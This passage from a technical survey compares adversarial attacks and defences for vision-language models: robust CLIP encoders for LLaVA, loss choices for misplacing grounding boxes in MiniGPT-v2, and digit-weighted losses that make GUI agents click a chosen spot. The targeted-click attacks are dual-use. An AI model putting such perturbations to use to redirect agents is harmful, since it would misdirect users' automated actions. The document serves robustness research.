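*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) and *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also use this kind of evaluation to test defences, but their scores are not comparable across papers. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 40.9 on attacked COCO images in the original FARE experiments and 52.8 in those of Wang, Xie and colleagues, who warn that they drew a different random sample of images. This 12-point gap is larger than many of the improvements these papers report, so each comparison below uses scores from a single paper.

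### What the defender maximises

The defender can choose a different loss for the inner maximisation from the one the attacker will use. Three losses are common for models like LLaVA.

**TeCoA**, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues published in 2023, trains CLIP's image encoder $\phi$ on ImageNet with a contrastive loss against class names. Let $\psi$ be CLIP's text encoder and $t_k$ the phrase "A photo of" followed by the name of class $k$. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the inner maximisation is

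$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{\exp\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}$$

This is the attack on a classifier, with $z$ as the altered image and similarities to class names as the logits.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the loss. It uses only ImageNet's class names, so training can distort how the encoder represents anything else, including details a caption may need, such as the colour of a car or the people standing next to it. Cosine similarity also ignores an embedding's length, so training can change that length freely, even though LLaVA's language model was trained on embeddings of the original length.

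**FARE** uses no labels and no text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}$, and looks for the altered image whose embedding is furthest from the original embedding of the unaltered image:

$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Lowering this maximum makes the new encoder harder to disturb. It also keeps the embeddings of unaltered images close to the old ones, because the unaltered image is one of the permitted choices of $z$. LLaVA can therefore use the new encoder without retraining.

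Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that keeping the embedding in place keeps its similarity to every possible text roughly constant. For any text $t$, with $\phi$ the new encoder,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2}{\lVert\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\rVert_2}\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\rVert_2$$

If the original embedding has length 20 and moves by 1, its similarity to any text can change by at most 0.1. TeCoA does not guarantee such a limit for texts outside its list of classes.

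Measurements on 500 ImageNet images fit this account. After training at 4/255, the average squared distance from the original embedding on unaltered images was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA. An attack raised these figures to 81.9 and 335.0, so most of TeCoA's distance was present before the attack. The ordinary encoder's squared distance under attack was 903.8.

FARE's loss is computed on one vector that summarises the whole image, whereas LLaVA uses the vectors for all the patches, taken from an earlier layer. In early experiments, Schlarmann and colleagues found that including all the vectors in the loss took more memory and brought no improvement.

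**Adversarial instruction tuning** uses the language-modelling loss of the whole system. Instruction tuning is the stage in which LLaVA learns to answer requests about images. For a prompt $p$ and a reference answer $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the inner maximisation is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},I+\delta,p)$$

This is the same loss that an untargeted caption attack uses with one reference, so the search can waste computation on perturbations that only make the model paraphrase that reference. Training on these perturbations still teaches the model to give the reference answer under attack.

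Malik and colleagues keep the image encoder fixed at this stage and adjust the language model and the layer connecting them. Wang, Xie and colleagues also adjust the encoder, but at a twentieth of the usual learning rate.

### What the three cost

FARE and TeCoA take little computation to train. In the comparison by Schlarmann and colleagues, each made two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, using about 0.2% of the computation that went into training CLIP. Neither method runs the language model during training. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues timed both under the same conditions, TeCoA took about 4% longer per batch than FARE.

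In adversarial instruction tuning, each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the language model, which in LLaVA has seven billion parameters. Both groups reduce the computation by using three to five steps and by training a small set of weights added to the language model instead of all its parameters. One of the models in *Double Visual Defense* took about a day and a half to train on 32 graphics processors.

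That was the smaller part of the computation, because Wang, Xie and colleagues had first trained a new CLIP model adversarially on web data. This training took about a week on a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips and processed some 5.8 billion image-text samples, over 2,000 times as many images as two passes through ImageNet.

### Changing the objective while the data stay the same

Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA and FARE on the same images with the same budgets and number of steps, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the objective. With encoders trained at 4/255, LLaVA's CIDEr on unaltered COCO images was 88.3 for TeCoA and 102.4 for FARE, compared with 115.5 for ordinary CLIP. Under attack at 2/255, the scores were 50.9 for TeCoA and 57.1 for FARE, and at 4/255 they were 35.3 and 40.9.

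FARE does better than TeCoA on captioning, although its training uses no captions. TeCoA is more accurate on ImageNet classification, the task its loss trains for, scoring 44.3% against FARE's 33.3% under attack at 4/255.

But FARE may not have made the captions any harder to disturb than TeCoA did. At 4/255, both encoders kept 40% of their clean COCO score, and at 2/255, TeCoA kept slightly more (58% against 56%). FARE's lead under attack is about what one would expect from its better captions on unaltered images. The measured embeddings fit this explanation, since TeCoA had moved them a long way before any attack.

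Attacks on the caption seem to work mainly by corrupting the image encoder's output, which would explain why a loss that uses no text can protect captions. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images using OpenFlamingo's gradients at 4/255 and tested them on LLaVA, which has the same image encoder but a different language model. LLaVA's score fell to 25.5. When they replaced its encoder with a FARE encoder trained at 2/255, it scored 115.9 on the same images. An attacker who can use the FARE encoder's own gradients does much more damage.

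Wang, Zhang and colleagues think that captions should still improve on FARE, and they add them in a second term. Their Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning uses the same loss for the inner maximisation and for training:

$$\max\big\{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t^-))-\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t^+))+a,\;0\big\}+\gamma\,\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $t^+$ is the image's own caption and $t^-$ is the most similar other caption in the batch. The first term is zero once the right caption leads by the margin $a$, set to 0.2. The second term is FARE's loss, weighted by $\gamma = 0.5$. They say this is, as far as they know, the first use of descriptive captions to supervise adversarial training, though *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) had already proposed guiding the adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP with high-quality text.

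All the methods in their comparison trained on COCO at 4/255. The scores are averages over the COCO and Flickr30k caption tests:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Unaltered images | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 102.4 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 26.6 | 20.9 |
| FARE | 82.7 | 39.2 | 30.6 |
| Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning | 80.8 | 41.5 | 32.7 |

The new method beats TeCoA by 14.9 points at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and by 11.8 at 4/255. At 2/255, 12.6 of the 14.9 points come from the term it shares with FARE. Captions add the other 2.3, but the method scores 1.9 points lower than FARE on unaltered images.

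Even 2.3 points may overstate the improvement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried eight combinations of $a$ and $\gamma$, and their published result comes from the best one. The average caption scores ranged from 38.3 to 41.5, and the lowest was below FARE's.

Which text is used matters more than whether text is used at all. The caption term alone gave a score of 30.1. Combining FARE's term with class-name supervision instead of captions gave 26.3, so class names made FARE considerably worse.

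TeCoA was also a weaker baseline here than in the earlier experiments. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. In a test of car models, the TeCoA encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet recognised 37.9% of unaltered pictures, but the one trained on COCO recognised only 20.3%. FARE, which does not use the labels, fell much less, from 63.8% with ImageNet to 61.9% with COCO. Part of the 14.9 points is therefore due to TeCoA's loss on class names, which suits COCO poorly.

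FARE produced better clean captions than TeCoA in this comparison, and it also kept more of its clean score at 2/255 (47% versus 41%).

### Changing the data and the scale

Adversarial training brings far larger gains when it is done during CLIP's pretraining. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained their encoder, ΔCLIP, to match images with their captions while attacking each batch of images to make the matches fail. The attack maximises the ordinary contrastive loss, so it resembles TeCoA's, with web captions in place of class names. They also added a captioning loss, which had helped in early experiments.

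They then built LLaVA models on ΔCLIP, with and without adversarial instruction tuning. CIDEr on COCO was as follows:

| Encoder and tuning | Unaltered images | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary tuning | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 |
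| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 |

Replacing FARE with ΔCLIP added 47 points at 4/255 and restored the clean score almost to the level of ordinary CLIP. Adversarial tuning with the language-modelling loss added at most another 4.3 points. The version tuned at 8/255 scored lower at the smaller budget than the version without adversarial tuning, and it lost 11.5 points on unaltered images.

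Targeted attacks gave similar results. At 4/255, none of the robust models produced any of the six target sentences, each tried on ten images. But their captions for the attacked images scored an average of 65.2 for TeCoA, 80.4 for FARE and 121.1 for ΔCLIP with ordinary tuning.

The table doesn't show what made ΔCLIP better, because ΔCLIP is a larger encoder than FARE and TeCoA, takes larger images and was trained on far more data. Its last stage was also trained at 8/255, while FARE and TeCoA were trained at 4/255.

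Malik and colleagues remove some of these differences by comparing AdvXLCLIP-L with a FARE encoder of the same size, which they retrained for the same image resolution. AdvXLCLIP-L scored 120.3 on unaltered COCO images and 53.1 under the staged attack at 8/255, while FARE scored 108.7 and 17.9. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, scored 57.2 under the same attack. Encoder size therefore accounts for about 4 points under attack, and training for about 35.

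They conclude that FARE is limited because it has to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings, and that large-scale adversarial training on image-text pairs matters most. The FARE encoder also had far less adversarial training, so their experiment supports the second claim better than the first. If they inserted FARE into an existing LLaVA but trained LLaVA around the other encoders, that difference also explains some of the gap between FARE and the others.

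It's less clear that the texts are essential. The one encoder in the LLaVA comparison that learned from images and class labels alone scored 11.3, but it was a smaller network and had trained only on ImageNet. A large encoder adversarially trained on web-scale images alone would be a fairer test.

### The language-modelling loss needs a robust encoder

Training on the loss that most closely matches the task fails when the encoder is not already robust. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial instruction tuning to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the model's average caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it scored zero under the staged attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried the same thing and reported a "completely crashed model".

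The likely reason is that the language model receives only the encoder's output. If an attack can make the encoder represent a bus as it would normally represent a dog, later layers cannot distinguish the two. Training those layers to output "bus" for that representation also makes their captions of real dogs less accurate.

With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same tuning raised the average caption score under the staged attack at 8/255 only slightly, from 41.6 to 43.5, and lowered the score on unaltered images from 96.1 to 92.1. When Malik and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps during tuning between one and five, the score under attack ranged from 42.1 to 43.5. Tuning the encoder as well reduced it to 35.1, so the encoder's earlier adversarial training contributed more to robustness than this stage could.

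Oddly, the language-modelling loss helped more with questions about images than with captions. Average accuracy on the questions rose from 25.9% to 30.2% under the staged attack. In *Double Visual Defense*, tuning at 8/255 raised accuracy on one set of questions from 41.1% to 52.4% under attack at the same strength, while the COCO caption score rose by only 4.9 points.

Adding random noise to an undefended model's input image before captioning takes much less computation than any of this. Malik and colleagues found that noise raised LLaVA's scores on attacked images from near zero to levels comparable with those of robust models, with little effect on unaltered images. This held even when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the image. They do not claim that noise would stop an attacker who knew about the defence and could fully adapt to it.

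### Objective, data or scale

The large gains in these papers come mainly from web-scale adversarial training. At the same encoder size and resolution, it scored about 35 CIDEr points higher than FARE under the strongest attack. Switching from class names to FARE's embedding distance gained about 6 points on COCO when the training data was ImageNet, and 12.6 points on average when it was COCO. Using captions in the encoder's loss, or adding the language-modelling loss on top of a robust encoder, typically gained 2 to 5 points.

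The training objective still matters when compute is limited. FARE needs no more compute than TeCoA and gives better captions with or without an attack, so it is the better choice for anyone who cannot retrain CLIP. Its loss does not use captions, but there is only weak evidence that captioning needs its own loss.

The web-scale encoders saw more varied images and richer texts, and they also trained for far longer, so these papers don't show how much of the 35 points the contrastive loss itself contributes. Finding out would require two experiments that none of them runs. One would train with FARE's loss on web-scale data, which is possible because that loss needs no labels and can use any collection of images. The other would train with ΔCLIP's contrastive loss on a small set of captioned images, using the same amount of computation as the web-scale encoders.

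## Moving a box or a click

A predicted box can be checked by computing its overlap with the true one, so an attacker doesn't first have to define "wrong", as they would for a caption. The difficulty is finding a loss that closely tracks where the box ends up. How closely a loss can do this depends on how the model produces its answer.

### Three ways to produce a box

**Ranking ready-made boxes.** ALBEF ranks candidate boxes from a separate object detector instead of learning to draw its own. *Align before Fuse* (2021), which introduced the model, does this with Grad-CAM, a technique for finding the parts of an image on which a network's output depends. ALBEF first computes a matching score for the image and the phrase. In one layer of its joint encoder, attention weights set how much each word draws on each patch of the image. Grad-CAM combines these weights with the gradient of the matching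 score to produce a heatmap with high values at the patches that support the match. Each candidate's score is the average heatmap value inside the box, as *Focusing On Targets For Improving Weakly Supervised Visual Grounding* (2023) explains.

This method picked a correct box 58.5% of the time on the validation set of RefCOCO+, a dataset of COCO photographs with phrases that each describe one object. That is a good result for a model trained without any boxes.

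The loss an attacker can use here is the matching loss. In *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2024) raised it with ten steps at 2/255, which cut accuracy from 58.4% to 36.5%. They ran the same kind of attack on visual entailment, where ALBEF judges whether a picture supports a sentence, and cut accuracy from 79.9% to 5.7%.

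In entailment, the attack raises the loss of the same classifier that gives the answer. In grounding, the matching score only shapes the heatmap, and the chosen box depends on how the heatmap's values compare with each other. If the average value is 0.8 in the right box and 0.4 in the best wrong one, an attack that halves every value doesn't change the choice. The candidate boxes also stay the same, because the detector produced them in advance, and even a useless heatmap will sometimes pick the right one by luck. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on question answering fell only from 75.8% to 48.7%, even though the attack there did target the model's own answer.

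An attacker who targeted the ranking directly would have to differentiate a gradient, because the heatmap already contains one. Zheng and colleagues use only the matching score.

They also tried replacing one word of the phrase without changing the image, which lowered accuracy to 49.2%. It is unclear how much of this drop is model error, because replacing one word of a short phrase such as "green shirt" can make a different box the right answer. Phrases in RefCOCO, a sister dataset, average 3.57 tokens (words or parts of words), according to *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023).

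**Predicting four numbers.** *TransVG* (2021) uses no candidates. The network outputs the box's position, width and height directly, and it learns from

$$L=L_{\text{smooth-L1}}(b,\hat b)+\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{GIoU}}(b,\hat b)$$

where $b$ is the predicted box, $\hat b$ the true one and $\lambda$ a weight. The first term measures how far the four numbers are from the correct ones. The second uses generalised IoU, which fixes a weakness of ordinary IoU that *A Better Loss for Visual-Textual Grounding* (2021) points out: IoU is zero for any two boxes that do not overlap, however far apart they are. Generalised IoU subtracts a penalty for the empty space between them. If $C$ is the smallest rectangle that contains both boxes, then

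$$\mathrm{GIoU}=\mathrm{IoU}-\frac{|C\setminus(b\cup\hat b)|}{|C|}$$

Two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels that touch side by side score 0. With a gap of 100 pixels between them, they score $-0.56$.

An attacker with access to the gradients can maximise this loss directly, and it measures nearly the same thing as the metric. Ordinary IoU would also work for an untargeted attack, because the boxes normally overlap at the start and the attack succeeds before the overlap reaches zero. A targeted attack needs generalised IoU because it has to move the box towards a region that the box doesn't yet overlap.

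Attacks on related models already work this way. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) makes an object detector misplace objects by adding both kinds of box loss to a class loss. *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers* (2024) attacks a tracker using the distance between its predicted box and randomly shifted and resized copies of that box.

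**Writing coordinates as text.** *Pix2seq* (2021), an object detector, writes each coordinate as a token from a fixed vocabulary, much as a captioner writes a word. Many general multimodal models now ground phrases in a similar way, some with special location tokens and others with ordinary digits.

When a model writes a box's coordinates as text, an attacker can use the gradient of the language-modelling loss on that text. The attacker can't optimise the box itself in the same way, because a program converts the text into numbers only after the model has chosen its tokens, and no useful gradient passes through that choice.

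An attack can also ignore the output format. Yin and colleagues attack OFA and UniTAB, two models that write boxes as sequences of tokens, by altering the image so that its features in every block of the network differ as much as possible from those of the original. Their loss does not involve boxes, so they can use it unchanged for six tasks.

### Two wrong coordinates

Suppose the true box is (20, 20, 60, 60), written as its left, top, right and bottom edges. A model under attack might output (21, 20, 61, 60) or (60, 20, 100, 60). Both answers have two wrong coordinates. The first has an IoU of 0.95 with the true box and still counts as correct. The second only touches the true box, so its IoU is 0.

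The language-modelling loss depends only on the probabilities of the correct tokens, so it can be identical in the two cases. Suppose a model writes each coordinate as one token and gives the correct second and fourth tokens a probability of 1. At each of the other two positions, it gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong token 0.6. The loss is 2.64 bits whether the wrong tokens are 21 and 61 or 60 and 100.

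The attacker may even prefer the harmless error. If another perturbation lowers the probability of each correct token to 0.1 and moves the remaining probability to 21 and 61, the loss rises to 6.64 bits, but the box moves by only one pixel.

Small errors of this kind may be quite likely. *Pix2seq* found that the embeddings of nearby coordinates are more similar than those of distant ones, so if a model's confidence in the coordinate 20 falls, its output may well change to 21 before it changes to 60.

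The same mismatch affects ordinary training. *R-VLM* (2025) argues that models trained with cross-entropy on coordinate tokens get no signal that their boxes should overlap the true ones. It proposes training on several other boxes alongside the true one, with less weight on boxes that overlap it less.

### Four attacks on MiniGPT-v2

In *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) attacked MiniGPT-v2, which writes coordinates as ordinary text. They had full access to the model and ran 100 PGD steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255, eight times the budget Zheng and colleagues used.

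The **embedding attack** makes the output of the image encoder $f$ as different as possible from its output for the original image:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\lVert f(I+\delta)-f(I)\rVert_2^2$$

FARE, the caption defence, trains against an almost identical search. The attack involves neither the phrase nor the box.

The **textual-box attack** lowers the probability of the true box, written as the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_L$, for a phrase $q$:

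$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log P(b_j\mid b_1,\dots,b_{j-1},I+\delta,q)$$

The **common-target attack** raises the probability of one chosen box $u$ regardless of the phrase:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log P(u_j\mid u_1,\dots,u_{j-1},I+\delta,q)$$

Gao and colleagues chose a box in the top left corner that covers 4% of the image.

The **permuted attack** uses the same formula with a different target for each phrase. If the image contains $N$ objects, the target for object $i$ is the true box of object $(i+1) \bmod N$. In a photograph of a man, a dog and a bicycle, the attack aims to make the model return the dog's box for the phrase describing the man, the bicycle's box for the dog, and the man's box for the bicycle.

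The results below are averages over the eight test splits of RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. An answer matches a box if their IoU is above 0.5.

| Attack | Measure | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Matches the true box | 81.2% | 23.2% |
| Textual box | Matches the true box | 81.2% | 38.9% |
| Common target | Matches the corner box | 0.1% | 61.8% |
| Permuted | Matches the next object's box | 8.9% | 30.1% |

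The paper's text prints 33.90% for the textual-box attack, but the eight results in its table average 38.90%.

### Why the textual attack did less damage

Gao and colleagues suggest that the embedding attack is stronger because it disrupts the image features directly. They say the textual attack mainly affects text generation, which may matter less in a task that relies heavily on the image. But both attacks change only the image, so the textual attack can affect the generated text only through the image encoder and must disturb the image features too.

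The common-target results suggest that the loss limits the untargeted attack. On one RefCOCO split, 63.9% of the answers were in the corner. Almost all of these must have been wrong, since the described object is hardly ever there. On the same split, the untargeted textual-box attack produced wrong answers in only 50.4% of cases, although it accepted any wrong box and had the same budget and number of steps. In at least 13% of cases, then, the untargeted attack failed even though a wrong box was possible within its budget.

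A targeted attack can minimise its loss only by making the model output the target. An untargeted attack can raise its loss a lot by making one coordinate token very improbable, though the box may hardly move. Gao and colleagues count only whether the IoU is above 0.5, so their results don't show how many of the boxes they counted as correct had shifted by a few pixels.

They attribute the gap between the two targeted attacks to the corner box being larger and always in the same place, while the permuted boxes vary in size and position. Size could matter, because a box can be off sideways by only a third of its width. In a square image, the corner box is a fifth of the image wide, so it can be off by about a fifteenth of the image's width, and a smaller box can be off by less. But the corner box covers only 4% of the image, and a person or a bus often takes up much more of a photograph.

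The target's fixed position probably matters more than its size. With a common target, the attack can succeed by making the model output the same string whatever the phrase. If the boxes are permuted, the model still has to distinguish the man from the dog and then give each the wrong box. A single altered image that has to work for all the phrases must also satisfy several different targets at once. One could measure how much size contributes by using a single target box per image and varying its size from image to image.

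The permuted attack's 30.1% also overstates its effect. On unaltered images, 8.9% of the answers already matched the next object's box, presumably because objects overlap or the model confused them. The attack therefore added about 21 percentage points, while the common-target attack added nearly 62.

### From boxes to clicks

Software agents that operate a computer or phone from screenshots also need grounding. A model for graphical user interfaces (GUIs) receives a screenshot and an instruction and outputs the coordinates of a click. If it outputs a box instead, the click goes to the centre of the box. The answer is correct if the click lands inside the right button, icon or text field.

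This changes which errors matter. If the true element is (20, 20, 60, 60) and the model outputs (35, 35, 45, 45), the IoU is only 0.06. An attack that shrank the box like this would count as a success on RefCOCO but would fail on a screen, because the centre of the box has not moved.

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tested three models on ScreenSpot-v2, a set of tasks on desktop, web and mobile screens. They used the embedding attack to cause untargeted errors and raised the probability of a target string to cause targeted ones, with the same budget and number of steps as Gao and colleagues. The targeted attack aimed for a patch in the top left corner that covered 0.04% of the screen, which is smaller than most icons and a hundredth of the share that Gao and colleagues used.

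| Model and resolution | Accuracy without attack | Share of accuracy lost, embedding attack | Clicks in the target, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, high | 82.3% | 59.0% | 0.4% |
| UGround, high | 86.8% | 41.3% | 9.9% |
| OS-Atlas, low | 44.9% | 63.4% | 3.7% |
| UGround, low | 70.2% | 70.9% | 23.3% |
| SeeClick, low | 52.1% | 72.7% | 76.3% |

Making a model click the wrong place was easy, but making the two newer models click a chosen place was hard, especially at high resolution. Zhao and colleagues suggest that OS-Atlas resisted the targeted attack because it outputs a box, which may be harder to move to a chosen place than a point.

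These models also misclick without an attacker. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) report in *GUI-Perturbed* that accuracy dropped by 27 to 56 percentage points when an instruction required spatial reasoning instead of naming the element directly. Setting the browser's zoom to 70% also reduced accuracy significantly.

### Putting the value of the digits into the loss

OS-Atlas and UGround output coordinates from 0 to 1000, one digit at a time. Changing the hundreds digit by one moves the coordinate by a tenth of the screen, while the same change in the ones digit moves it by a thousandth. The language-modelling loss treats the two changes alike. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, propose two losses that account for place value, one for untargeted attacks and one for targeted attacks.

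The untargeted loss replaces each digit with its average under the model's probabilities. Let $p_j(v)$ be the probability of digit $v$ at position $j$, computed over the ten digits only, and let $a_j$ be the place value (100, 10 or 1). The "soft" coordinate is

$$\tilde c=\sum_{j} a_j\sum_{v=0}^{9} v\,p_j(v)$$

It changes smoothly with the image, so the attack can follow its gradient. Ran and Zhao compute a soft click from these coordinates and maximise its squared distance from the centre of the correct element. As in Show-and-Fool, they use teacher forcing during the search.

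If the correct coordinate is 240 and the attack moves half of the hundreds digit's probability from 2 to 7, the soft coordinate becomes 490. Moving half of the ones digit's probability from 0 to 9 raises the coordinate only to 244.5. The attack therefore concentrates on the digits that move the click furthest.

The soft coordinate is an average over possible answers, so the model may never output it. If the hundreds digit is 2 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4, the soft coordinate has moved by 280, but a greedy decoder still outputs 2. This loss therefore does not guarantee an error either, although it tracks the position of the click much more closely than the token loss does.

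Averages work badly when the attacker needs a particular digit. If the target digit is 5 and the model splits its probability equally between 2 and 8, the average is exactly 5, but the model will not write 5. For targeted attacks, Ran and Zhao therefore return to the probability of the target digits $d_j$ and weight each position by its place value:

$$L_T=-\frac{\sum_j a_j\log p_j(d_j)}{\sum_j a_j}$$

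Here $j$ indexes the digits of all the coordinates in the answer. In a three-digit number, the hundreds digit gets 90% of the weight, the tens digit 9% and the ones digit 1%.

This kind of weighting can also be used to train grounding models. *IoU-PD* (2026) weights the tokens of an answer partly by each digit's decimal position.

### What the numerical value adds

Ran and Zhao compared the losses on ScreenSpot-v2 at 16/255 with 100 steps each, using only tasks that the model got right without an attack. For targeted attacks, they randomly picked another element on the same screen as the target. "Equal digits" in the table is the log-probability loss on the digits alone, without place values.

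| Loss | OS-Atlas, untargeted | UGround, untargeted | OS-Atlas, targeted | UGround, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens of the answer | 37.9% | 27.1% | 13.1% | 15.6% |
| Embedding distance | 58.5% | 42.2% | – | – |
| Equal digits | 43.9% | 27.0% | 35.2% | 50.7% |
| Digits weighted by place | 62.7% | 53.9% | 44.9% | 62.7% |
| Soft coordinate | 75.1% | 72.9% | 15.7% | 27.6% |

The untargeted results support their argument well. Restricting the loss to the digits gained 6 points on OS-Atlas and none on UGround. Weighting those digits by place value added 19 points on OS-Atlas and 27 on UGround, and the soft coordinate added a further 12 and 19.

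These results also count against Gao and colleagues' explanation. As on MiniGPT-v2, the embedding attack beat the attack that uses the loss on the answer's tokens. But the soft-coordinate attack, which is also computed from the model's text output, beat the embedding attack by 17 and 31 points. Attacks through the text output can evidently do more damage than attacks on the features if their loss reflects the position the model predicts.

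For targeted attacks, restricting the loss to the digits helps more than weighting them by place value. Ran and Zhao report gains of 32 and 47 points over the loss on all tokens, of which 22 and 35 come from the restriction and only 10 and 12 from the weights. OS-Atlas's reference answer repeats the instruction and contains several formatting markers, so leaving them out could plausibly help. UGround's answer is little more than two numbers in brackets, and it isn't obvious why the restriction more than triples the success rate on that model. Part of the reason may be that the digit losses also compare each digit only with the other nine instead of the whole vocabulary. An experiment that separately varied which tokens the loss includes and which alternatives each digit is compared with would show which change matters.

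The rerun of the embedding attack came within a percentage point of Zhao and colleagues' high-resolution result, so the two sets of experiments seem comparable. The attack using the loss on all tokens, however, succeeded far more often than in the 2025 tests, where it reached the tiny corner patch in 0.4% of cases on OS-Atlas and 9.9% on UGround. With ordinary elements as targets, the two models' success rates were close (13.1% and 15.6%), so it is doubtful that outputting a box protected OS-Atlas in the 2025 tests. With the digit losses, though, OS-Atlas is again clearly harder to redirect.

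The larger targets may not explain the difference either. When Ran and Zhao split their targets into four groups by area, the loss on all tokens worked better on the smallest (19.4% on OS-Atlas and 17.6% on UGround) than on the largest (9.0% and 13.2%). Distance from the original element had a clearer effect, and a corner is far from most elements. In the quarter of tasks where the target was furthest away, the place-weighted attack succeeded 32.0% of the time on OS-Atlas and 52.0% on UGround, well below its overall rates.

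### Where the attack falls short

Under teacher forcing, the place-weighted attack made the target's hundreds digit the most probable one in 96.1% of cases on OS-Atlas. When the model generated its answer freely, only 58.0% of the hundreds digits matched the target. Such a gap can arise because, as the guarantee for Show-and-Fool's hinge loss shows, a greedy decoder follows the target only as long as every earlier token is right.

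Place weighting gives up some accuracy in the ones digits. On OS-Atlas, the target's ones digit had an average probability of 0.18 with place weighting and 0.36 with equal weights. A wrong ones digit hardly moves the click, but the model then conditions the next coordinate on a number that the attack never used in its search.

On both models, the typical failed click landed about half a screen from the target's centre. The original, correct element was typically 0.42 of a screen from the target, so in many of these cases the model may have kept clicking near the correct element.

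Weighting by place is also only a rough measure of distance. It treats 4 and 9 as equally wrong when the target digit is 5, a limitation that Ran and Zhao acknowledge. Adjacent coordinates on either side of a round hundred, such as 399 and 400, may also have no digit in common, so a model that gives 399 a high probability gets a very high loss when the target is 400.

The attack needs the victim's own gradients. When Ran and Zhao tried the altered screenshots on the other model, targeted attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time from OS-Atlas to UGround and 8.7% in reverse. Untargeted attacks transferred better, but the soft-coordinate attack lost its clear advantage over the embedding attack. It succeeded 17.0% of the time from OS-Atlas to UGround, against 14.2% for the embedding attack, and 38.6% from UGround to OS-Atlas, against 54.7%. A loss that closely follows the victim's digits may depend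 more on that particular model than one that only corrupts the image features.

JPEG compression or a slight blur also removed most of the attack's effect. Untargeted success rates fell from about 75% to between 13% and 21%, and targeted success rates fell below 5%. The same processing reduced the models' accuracy on ordinary screenshots by up to 5 points. Ran and Zhao did not include compression or blur in the attack's search, so these figures do not show how well either would work against an attacker who expected it.

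Both victim models write coordinates one decimal digit at a time, and the formulas depend on this. For a model with one token per coordinate, the average would have to be taken over the coordinate values instead. GUI-Actor, a recent model, selects a place on the screen without writing coordinates, so it has no digits to attack.

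## Changing what an image-text search returns

Whether a search result is right depends on everything else in the gallery, unlike a predicted box, which is judged only against the object. An attacker can make a search fail by pushing the correct items down the ranking or by lifting a wrong item above them, but the result stays the same if neither shift is large enough.

### A rank depends on the competitors

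Let $P$ be the set of gallery items that are correct for a query $q$, and let $S_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th highest similarity that any wrong item has with $q$. Ties aside, no correct item appears among the first $k$ results exactly when

$$S_{(k)}>\max_{p\in P}S(q,p)$$

For $k=1$, this compares the best wrong item with the best correct one, much as the margin attack on a classifier compares logits. An attacker who knew the whole gallery could directly maximise the difference between the two sides. The published attacks below use simpler losses, and the earliest involves only one image and one caption.

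Suppose the query is a photograph of a dog catching a frisbee on a beach, and the gallery holds five captions, three of them correct. The similarity scores are invented.

| Caption | Correct? | Original photograph | Attack on the top caption | Attack on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog catches a frisbee on the beach | Yes | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| A brown dog leaps for a disc | Yes | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
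| A dog plays beside the sea | Yes | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| A man throws a frisbee in a park | No | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Two horses walk along a beach | No | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The attack on the top caption moves it from first place to last, a complete success for that pair alone. But R@1 does not change, because another correct caption, "A brown dog leaps for a disc", moves up to first place. The attack on all three correct captions puts the caption about the man in the park first, although it lowers no similarity by more than 0.12. The attacker could also leave the correct captions alone and raise that caption's similarity from 0.27 to 0.37.

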